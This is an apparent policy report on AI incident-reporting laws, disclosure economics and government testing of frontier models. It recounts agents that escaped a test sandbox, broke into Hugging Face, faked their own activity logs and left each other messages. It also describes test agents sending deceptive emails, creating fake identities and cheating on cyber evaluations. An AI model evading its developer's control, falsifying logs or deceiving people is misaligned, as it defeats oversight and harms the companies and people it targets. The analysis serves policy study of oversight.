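### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at OES, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His conclusion is easy to defend under three of the four definitions.

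The law counts theft of model weights or loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was, so neither definition applies, regardless of what the agents took and even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of them.

The agents' conduct fits the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk almost word for word, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the harm was too small to meet the definition. Nobody has suggested that it came near the $1 billion threshold, and the Act doesn't count a fall in a company's share price.

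The deception definition is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require any injury. Besides leaving each other messages, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, which draws on METR's investigation. This looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The Act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

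Lawyers could still argue at length over whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that cover their tracks while attacking a real company seem more dangerous than agents that don't. OpenAI could reply that its agents were trying to cheat on a test, and that a break-in at a website for AI models falls far short of 50 deaths.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, and METR's report also came out in late August. He may therefore have ruled out the deception definition before he knew about the faked logs. OES still sounded reluctant in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

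The developer applies these definitions before OES does. If it reads the deception clause narrowly, it files no report, and OES never gets the chance to disagree. Snow could have an opinion on this breach only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made it public.

A report filed by the Act's 15-day deadline would have been nearly useless anyway. OpenAI did not understand what had happened until 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to tell the state, two weeks after it told everyone else. A report prompted by the security alert of 27 June could have helped. If the Act had covered any model that reaches the internet from a test meant to keep it offline, the 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July, when its agents were already inside Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in.

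California had considered a broader rule. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who went on to write SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. It gave developers 72 hours to report, among other things, a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. (OpenAI's lawyers would have had something to argue about there too.)

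Since the breach, almost everyone involved has asked for a wider definition. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it wanted the Act to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sought advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. The resulting recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, his office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). AB 1, a bill to toughen the Act, followed on 7 December, and Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) expects it to pass in similar form.

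A wider definition might overwhelm OES with trivial reports. The governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A few dozen reports a year would be manageable, but these are only the incidents that became public. If developers had to report every time an agent broke a rule inside the company, there might be thousands. A sensible rule might require developers to report any unauthorised access to a system outside their test environment, whether or not it did damage. The state would then learn about near misses, whereas under most of the present definitions it learns of an incident only after someone gets hurt.

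### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The European Union's rules are in its AI Act and in a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply.

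| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Injury or death, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Serious cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure, deaths, other serious harm |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
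| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but its law probably doesn't cover more incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk in the same way, so the July breach would probably have fallen below New York's threshold as well. According to the terms quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer can therefore delay the deadline by taking longer to investigate.

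The EU's trigger suits a case like this better. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read the Code as requiring developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. The Code gives developers five days to report such a breach after they become aware that their model was involved. On that timetable, OpenAI would have had to report by 25 July, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

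It is less clear whether the Code covers a purely internal model, because its duties formally apply to models on the European market. Kwon and Casper point to a recital in the AI Act that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system for the developer's own use. But that system must be in use in the EU, and nobody has tested how far the argument goes. A model that runs only on servers in California may well fall outside the Code.

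### A regulator that has to know before it can ask

These rules all depend on the developer coming forward. Kwon and Casper explain why a regulator would find it hard to act first. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its rules, then demands documents, checks them and punishes any violation. With internal deployment, it can't get past the first step. Whether the rules apply depends on how much computing power the developer used, what the model can do and how staff are using it. The developer has all this information, and the regulator can't compel the developer to share any of it before establishing that the rules apply.

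Their clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. These powers are sweeping, but the department would have to know which developers to ask. A company could break the rules with a powerful internal model for years, and nobody outside the company would find out unless an employee talked or the company released the model.

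This circularity is less of a problem for famous companies, since officials don't need a subpoena to learn that OpenAI trains frontier models. New York will require large developers to register and renew every two years, which California does not, and this can help officials identify less famous ones. But officials can't learn from a list of companies what models those companies have internally.

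After a public scandal, officials can use their general powers of investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. The circle is therefore a problem mainly for dangers that have left no trace outside the company, which are also the ones where the company's evidence matters most.

SB 53's quarterly summaries are the best attempt to break the monopoly, because large developers must send them even when no one suspects a problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the Act's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find that the Act relies heavily on trust but has no independent mechanism for verification. OES receives the developer's summary of its own assessment,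 without the underlying data. If the developer assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools in February, the January assessment may no longer describe the model accurately.

Developers also have a lot of freedom over what to put in the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies this. It proposes a list that includes how long models work without human steering, who can use them, which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it has tested its safeguards. If in the spring OpenAI had answered truthfully about its monitoring, OES might have learned how little the company monitored its research tests. Some of this information would be valuable to competitors, but the summaries are already confidential.

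It would also help to require developers to certify each quarter in which they had no reportable incidents. At present, when OES receives no reports, it can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody noticed, or a developer decided an incident didn't count. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

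### How to read a company's silence

Economists have a theory of what an official should conclude when no incident reports arrive. The most optimistic version comes from Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who argued in separate 1981 papers that no one should be able to hide anything by staying silent.

In a simplified case, every model has a level of danger between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible), with all levels equally likely. The developer knows the level and can prove it. It can't lie, but it can keep quiet, and it wants officials to think the model is safe. If every developer kept quiet, officials would assume the average, 0.5. A developer with a model at 0.3 would then gain by proving it, as would any other developer with a model below 0.5. Once they had all come forward, officials would assume that the remaining models averaged 0.75. Developers with models below 0.75 would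 then come forward too, raising the average for the rest to 0.875. This would continue until only the worst model was left, and officials could identify it by its developer's silence.

This holds only if disclosure is easy, developers can't get away with lying, and officials know that the developer has the evidence. If it held for AI companies, California would hardly need SB 53. The law helps deter lying by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials usually don't know what evidence a developer has.

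Suppose the developer has evidence about the danger with probability *p*, and officials can't tell whether it does. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, analyzed this kind of problem in 1985. A developer with no evidence has nothing to report, so one with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for it. The developer will disclose any danger below some cut-off *t* and withhold anything above it.

To find *t*, consider a developer whose model is exactly at the cut-off. It must be indifferent between disclosing and keeping quiet, so *t* has to equal the danger that officials infer from silence. The silent developers are of two kinds. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no evidence, and their average danger is 1/2. A share *p*(1 − *t*) are hiding something, and their average danger is (1 + *t*)/2. Setting *t* equal to the average for both kinds together gives

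*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2] / (1 − *pt*)

This simplifies to *pt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

*t* = (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*

If *p* is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and *t* is 2/3. Developers disclose results below 2/3 and withhold the worst third. Half of all developers are silent, and half of the silent ones are withholding a bad result.

| Chance that the developer has evidence | Cut-off *t* | What it withholds |
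|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | The worst 41% of results |
| 75% | 0.67 | The worst 33% |
| 96% | 0.83 | The worst 17% |
| 99% | 0.91 | The worst 9% |
| 100% | 1 | Nothing |

Even when officials are 99 percent sure that a developer has evidence, it can hide the worst 9 percent of results, which are the ones that might justify emergency powers. If officials are only 75 percent sure and hear nothing, they should estimate the danger at 0.67. If they would take emergency measures only above 0.8, a developer whose model is at 0.95 can avoid those measures by keeping quiet.

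The model assumes officials are good at this kind of reasoning. Real officials may infer nothing when a developer reports nothing and go on assuming an average danger of 0.5, in which case developers can hide the worst half of cases. On the other hand, real developers care about more than looking safe. Anthropic volunteered alarming facts about Mythos Preview, which no developer in the model would do.

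The Hugging Face breach probably made it easier for developers to get away with silence. Before July, an official might have assumed that a leading developer would know if its own models were attacking another company, but OpenAI didn't know that its models were attacking Hugging Face. Dye's model counts only evidence the developer has understood, so *p* is lower than officials thought, and the next developer to keep quiet can more plausibly say that it hadn't noticed either.

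### Why a duty to report needs a duty to test

A reporting law addresses the problem directly by punishing developers that hide bad news, but it can also leave them with less news to report. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two economists who study law, explain why in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). A firm that may keep bad results to itself has more reason to test, because it can advertise the good results and withhold the rest. Having to publish everything makes testing riskier for the firm. Compulsory disclosure makes more of the existing results public, but it can discourage firms from producing them, so it isn't always better for the public.

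The example above, with *p* at 0.75, shows how large the effect can be. When disclosure is voluntary, officials infer a 0.67 from silence, so that is how they see an untested model. A developer that tests will disclose any result below 2/3 and hide the others, so its model will look like a 0.44 on average, an improvement of 0.22. Now suppose the law compels disclosure and every developer obeys. Silence then means only that the developer hasn't tested, so officials see an untested model as a 0.5. A developer that tests must reveal the result, which also averages 0.5, so it gains nothing on average and has to pay for the test.

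Developers have other reasons to test. They want products that work, many of their staff care about safety, and a model that attacks a customer is bad for business. So SB 53 won't stop testing, but it might still discourage an optional test that a worried researcher proposes a week before a release, since a bad result would have to go into a public summary.

The usual reply is that a duty to disclose must come with a duty to test, so that developers can't stay ignorant on purpose. A duty to test also makes it harder for a developer to do what Dye describes and conceal a bad result by passing as uninformed. If officials know that every developer has run a certain test, *p* for that test is close to 1, and a developer that doesn't disclose the result appears to be hiding something bad.

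SB 53 contains a weak version of this. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities, and they can be fined for not following it. But they write the framework themselves and can change it as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED. Such a duty is better than none because outsiders can see when a company changes it, but officials can't rely on it to learn which tests the company has run.

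A duty to test would not have been enough in July either, because the breach resulted from a test. A law would also have to require monitoring, and good monitoring is harder to specify than a test.

### DuPont and PFOA

The United States has had a reporting duty of this kind for chemicals since the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Section 8(e) of the Act requires a manufacturer to immediately give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. This duty is broader than SB 53's because it covers evidence of a danger even if no one has been hurt.

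DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. According to the EPA, the company had evidence by 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and it later found the chemical in drinking water near the plant. DuPont reported neither finding, though the law required it to. The EPA learned of them in 2001 from Rob Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's internal documents while suing the company on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying.

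The EPA brought a case in 2004, and DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. DuPont paid $10.25 million in penalties and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental statute. DuPont's sales that year were more than $25 billion, so the whole settlement equaled about six hours of sales. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to people who said that PFOA had made them ill. The lawsuits cost far more than the reporting law's penalties, but they came decades too late to make DuPont speak up in 1981.

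DuPont tested its workers' blood and the local water and had the results on file, so the problem was not the avoidance of testing that Polinsky and Shavell would fear. The company argued that it had no duty to report the results because they did not show a substantial risk. An AI developer has just as much room to decide that a model's deception does not show a "materially increased catastrophic risk."

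One scandal can't show how often companies break a reporting law, since reports that arrive on time don't make the news. An amnesty the EPA offered in 1991 provides better evidence. The agency reduced and capped penalties for companies that searched their own files for information they should already have reported under section 8(e), and they sent in more than 10,000 overdue studies and reports. Many of these may have been minor, or late because of honest confusion about a vague threshold, but the EPA had been missing them. California could try a similar amnesty for incidents in old test logs, especially since Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models only after break-ins by OpenAI's models became public.

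AI developers may be harder to catch than DuPont was. PFOA hardly breaks down, so it was still in the water and in people's blood when Bilott, a cattle farmer's lawyer, investigated, and the company had kept its paperwork. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep logs, and a model that misbehaves only on its developer's servers may leave no other evidence. The EPA could have demanded DuPont's studies at any time in those twenty years, but it had no particular reason to ask for them until Bilott gave it one.

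## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The EPA could have found PFOA without DuPont's help by testing the water near the plant. Governments can also test AI models themselves and learn of dangers that no company has reported. But an unreleased model is on its developer's servers, so a government needs the developer's cooperation to test it. In the United States and Britain, developers cooperate voluntarily.

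### The order of 2 June

The American scheme comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA.

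The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. This part of the order does not authorise officials to require a licence or permit for a new model.

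The NSA director can therefore declare a model dangerous but gains no power to act by doing so. A developer could learn that its model was far above the threshold and release it the next day without violating the order. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, find no penalty for staying out of the scheme, but they expect practical disadvantages, since such a company may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Ten days after signing the order, the administration shut down Anthropic's newest models by other means, which probably made the scheme feel less voluntary.

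The length of the access period was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft Trump refused to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials whom the framework's designers must consult, but the NSA keeps the power to designate models.

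The 30-day period gives the government more time than it appears to, because it comes before the partners get the model, and they usually get it before the public does. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. If they started on 17 March and the scheme had existed then, the government could have asked for access from 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's own staff began using an early version. There might have been nothing to hand over yet, but officials could have started work at about the same time as the staff. However, the order allows for "up to" 30 days, so a developer could also comply by offering a single afternoon.

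The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold.

Because the benchmark is secret, a developer can't train its model to do well or badly on it, and the NSA can include methods of attack that it would never publish. The agency may learn something about a model that its developer doesn't know. But outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, and a hospital or a foreign government may never hear which models have crossed it.

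### The unpublished framework

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the officials' deadline at 1 August. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met at the White House and agreed to a framework that the administration does not plan to publish. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) and other press reports, which rely on unnamed sources.

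By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would fill the gap in the June order. But Nolan's source says the framework doesn't clearly define that phrase or "state-of-the-art". Several officials from different parts of the administration will run the reviews, rather than a single agency.

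The government reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes sense because tests of an early version can understate the danger, as AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview did. A launch-ready model also has the safeguards that the public version will have, so testers can try to defeat them.

The drawback is that officials find out late. By the time a model is nearly ready to launch, the developer's staff may have used it for months, and the company has probably set a date and told its customers. It is much easier to tell a company that its model needs work while the model is unfinished than a week before the launch. Officials could test both an early version, for a first warning, and the finished model, for a final check, but that would take twice the work.

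The framework also appears to omit open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme was never likely to get early access to Chinese models, so omitting them may make little difference. The omission matters more when an American company wants to publish its weights. Officials can test an open-weight model without permission once it is out, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then nobody can recall it, so testing before release is more valuable for these models than for any other kind.

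Under one reported term, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the 30 days, and its employees would have only limited access to it. If the report is accurate, this is an unusual American limit on internal deployment. But it applies only to models that a developer has chosen to submit, and it doesn't cover any earlier internal use.

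Critics disagree about whether the scheme is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook only the companies have seen can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". They could both be right. Since outsiders can't read the framework, officials could be lenient with one company and severe with another, and no outsider could show that they had departed from the rules.

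### AISI's own evidence

Britain has done more than most countries to study AI models itself. The government set up AISI in 2023, and AISI reports that it studied more than 30 frontier systems over the next two years. In late 2024, AISI and the American institute that later became CAISI jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. AISI publishes many of its results and has released its testing software for anyone to use, so other governments can learn from it what they would otherwise have to ask AI companies.

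CAISI has published less information that outsiders could use to judge its work. It tested Kimi K3 with AISI in July, and Anthropic says it approved of Fable 5's safeguards.

Developers give AISI access voluntarily, but the American government may also have some influence over that access. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It doesn't explain the US government's role. Washington had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June, so Britain may have needed its consent as well as the companies'.

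### The Zero Energy test

AISI's most striking result so far came on 1 December, after it tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range. The American security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no planted weakness for the models to find.

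Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate Windows domains, for corporate work, management and research. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for attacks, and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI gave the models no help beyond their goal, which was to take control of the research domain by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password.

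| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

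AISI misconfigured a router, which made the task easier than it had intended. The models were supposed to break into the computers at the edge of the network first and work inwards, but a model could instead disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and reach the protected servers directly. The result shows what these models can do once they have a foothold inside, and is weaker evidence that they could break in from the internet. Attackers often get such a foothold by tricking an employee, so the result is still worrying for companies.

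The network also had no human or AI defenders, so the models didn't have to hide. A good security team might have noticed something during a 15-hour attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects passwords and similar secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. On the other hand, many real organisations have years of forgotten accounts and old software, and Zero Energy had none. The result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into any bank for $168. The comparison between the models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, though AISI doesn't appear to have established whether Sol would have succeeded with more time.

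Constantin dates AISI's tests of the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. OpenAI rated its cyber capability "Critical", the company's own term, and AISI says its results support that rating. A government body therefore had direct evidence of the danger before the model's public release and could use that evidence to check OpenAI's judgement. This is a large improvement on April, when most officials had to take Anthropic's word.

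AISI had no power to stop the launch, and nothing suggests that it wanted to. Britain responded with a warning to defenders about two weeks after the launch, when the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for all of them. The delay is easier to justify because the version on sale had safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test.

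### An incident in AISI's own tests

A government that tests dangerous models can also cause accidents. In July AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs, when some of the agents targeted real people and organisations. Nolan reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards.

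This was similar to what OpenAI's agents did in the same month. AISI found the incident itself, published an account of it, and has since been adding network controls and real-time monitoring. But a government that wants independent evidence has to run these tests, and each additional site that runs a frontier model without safeguards is another place it can escape from.

### What the developer still controls

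AISI chose the network, the goal and the scoring method, but OpenAI decided what AISI could test on the network. A developer controls, first, which model it hands over. By 1 December, AISI had reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test models from other laboratories later (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Until it does, the British government can't tell from its own results whether Anthropic's or Google's best models could also solve Zero Energy. A developer with several unreleased models could also submit a weaker one, and a government without its own people inside the company would have trouble finding out that a stronger one existed.

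The developer chooses the stage at which testers see the model. A test result describes one version, and the developer knows better than anyone how much that version differs from the one it will release or use internally. AISI learned this with Mythos Preview. As a simple remedy, the developer could give the government a hash of the tested model's weights, and later a hash of the released model's weights. Matching hashes would show that the weights were the same, but only if someone could check that the hashes came from the real files. They would not reveal a change in the tools around the model.

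If a model refuses to attack a network while its safeguards are on, testers can't tell whether it could carry out the attack once a jailbreak got past them. They need a version with the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and the normal version to measure how well the safeguards hold. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only what the models can do with the cyber safeguards disabled. Outsiders can't turn off the filters on a company's servers or the model's trained tendency to refuse, so testers need the developer's help here too.

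The amount of computing power an AI agent is allowed to use can change a test's result. Agents read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many an agent may use. AISI has found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. At the same price per token, the $50 run used about 22 million. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would probably have recorded twelve failures and concluded that the network was secure against this model.

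Testers also need help with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and divide up a long task. AISI says that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guide might have improved the results. The developer's engineers have spent months learning how to get the best out of their model, while visiting testers may have only days. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, if the dates in November cover all its work on the model. The median run by the slower GPT-6 Astra would have taken nearly half that time.

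The largest gap concerns models that a developer does not intend to release. The American access period ends with a release to partners, so it never begins for a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI's agents were running mostly on such a model when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer may ask the NSA about any model in development, but doing so is voluntary. AI companies did tell the NSA about their unreleased models' progress on breaking encryption, but in private talks that began before the August framework existed.

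### Why a test cannot prove that a model is safe

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research domain, so it can take over a similar network under the same conditions. Testers still need to read the logs, because a success may come from a fault in the test. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and it might have missed the router error if it had not read the logs carefully.

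Failures are much harder to interpret, even when nothing is wrong with the test. Suppose a model fails *n* times in a row. The highest success rate *q* that is still consistent with this, at the usual 95 percent confidence, satisfies

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

For twelve failures, *q* is about 22 percent. A model that fails all twelve of its runs might therefore still succeed in a fifth of its attempts. An attacker who could try ten times would then have an 89 percent chance of getting in at least once, for about $1,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. (Real defenders might notice the earlier attempts, which would lower the chance.)

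To bring the upper bound on *q* below 1 percent, the testers would need 299 failures in a row. At $168 a run this would cost about $50,000, which a government can easily afford. But all 299 runs would use the same network, token budget and scaffolding, and no number of repetitions would rule out that the model could succeed with a better prompt or ten times as many tokens. For some dangers testers can't look for a success directly, because nobody will let a model help make a real pathogen to see whether it works. They have to use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work and guess at the rest.

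Models often suspect that they are being tested, and in one AISI experiment an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out AISI's name.

Testing is much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A single alarming result can move officials who had been calm, so testing is useful to a government that fears missing an emergency, but less useful to one that wants to reassure people. If a developer reported that its own model might be dangerous and AISI then failed to reproduce the finding, the minister should probably still believe the developer.

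### Bills to make testing compulsory

The best-known recent bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary lists independent audits, incident reporting, risk-management frameworks and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size. The summary doesn't mention compulsory testing by a government body. If the bill's text matches the summary, the act would require outside scrutiny but leave it to private auditors.

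Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The June order instead gives the main decision to the head of an intelligence agency. The NSA probably has the better hackers, but it rarely explains itself in public. A civilian body such as CAISI could run the tests and publish most of the results, with the NSA supplying the classified ones.

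The bill has made little progress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits and incident reporting, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

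An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, from June, would have written existing federal programmes into law and allowed the federal government to override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If such a law overrode SB 53, officials could lose the reports that SB 53 requires from developers and gain only a voluntary testing programme.

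Lawmakers who want compulsory government testing have several designs to choose from:

| Design | Must developers take part? | Who tests? | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | No | NSA and other agencies | No |
| FRONTIER Act, by its summary | Yes | Independent auditors | The summary mentions no such power |
| Compulsory evaluation without a veto | Yes | CAISI | No |
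| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | Department of Energy | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part |
| Amodei's proposal of June | Yes | Outside assessors | Yes, if the risks are unacceptable |

If the main problem is that officials don't know about a danger, a law requiring CAISI to evaluate every frontier model would fix most of it, even if CAISI had no power to block any of them. The government already has other ways to act, as it showed in June with a single letter. At the time, officials lacked a reliable judgement of how serious the danger was, which CAISI could have supplied if it had already tested the model.

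Leaving out the veto also makes it a little easier for developers to be honest with the testers. If a bad result can stop a product worth billions, the developer has a strong incentive to submit a tame version, offer little help with the scaffolding and dispute each finding. That incentive is weaker when the result is only advice, but it remains because an alarming report could still lead to an order like the one against Fable 5.

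The best argument for a veto concerns open-weight models. If CAISI finds on Monday that a model is dangerous and the developer publishes the weights on Tuesday, the finding comes too late to be much use. A compulsory waiting period would cover this case without a full licensing system. The developer would have to wait, say, two weeks after CAISI delivered its results. Officials who wanted to stop the release would have to use some other legal power within that time and give reasons that a court could examine.

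Both designs would work much better if the duty to submit a model began with its first serious internal use instead of its release. For Mythos Preview, that would have been 24 February. OpenAI would also have had to submit the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach, and AISI or CAISI might have learned in the spring how readily it left its test environment. Developers would object that they train many models and abandon most of them, so the law would need a threshold, perhaps based on computing power or on how many employees use the model. The government would then depend on the developer to report when a model crossed the threshold, the same weakness that limits California's reporting law. But a fact about the developer's own computers, such as how long a training run lasted, leaves less room for interpretation than whether a model is dangerous, and a lie about it is easier to prove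 afterwards.

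## Outside auditors: METR's review of Anthropic and the White House Accord

A government that tests a model sees only what the model does during the test. The developer keeps the logs of what the model has done inside the company, but an outside auditor may get to read them. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models and, at OpenAI's request, examined the Hugging Face breach. Both companies kept some control over what METR could see or publish.

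### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little harm. One section contains Claude's own review of the argument. The report covers Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", so outsiders at least learn that a second model exists.

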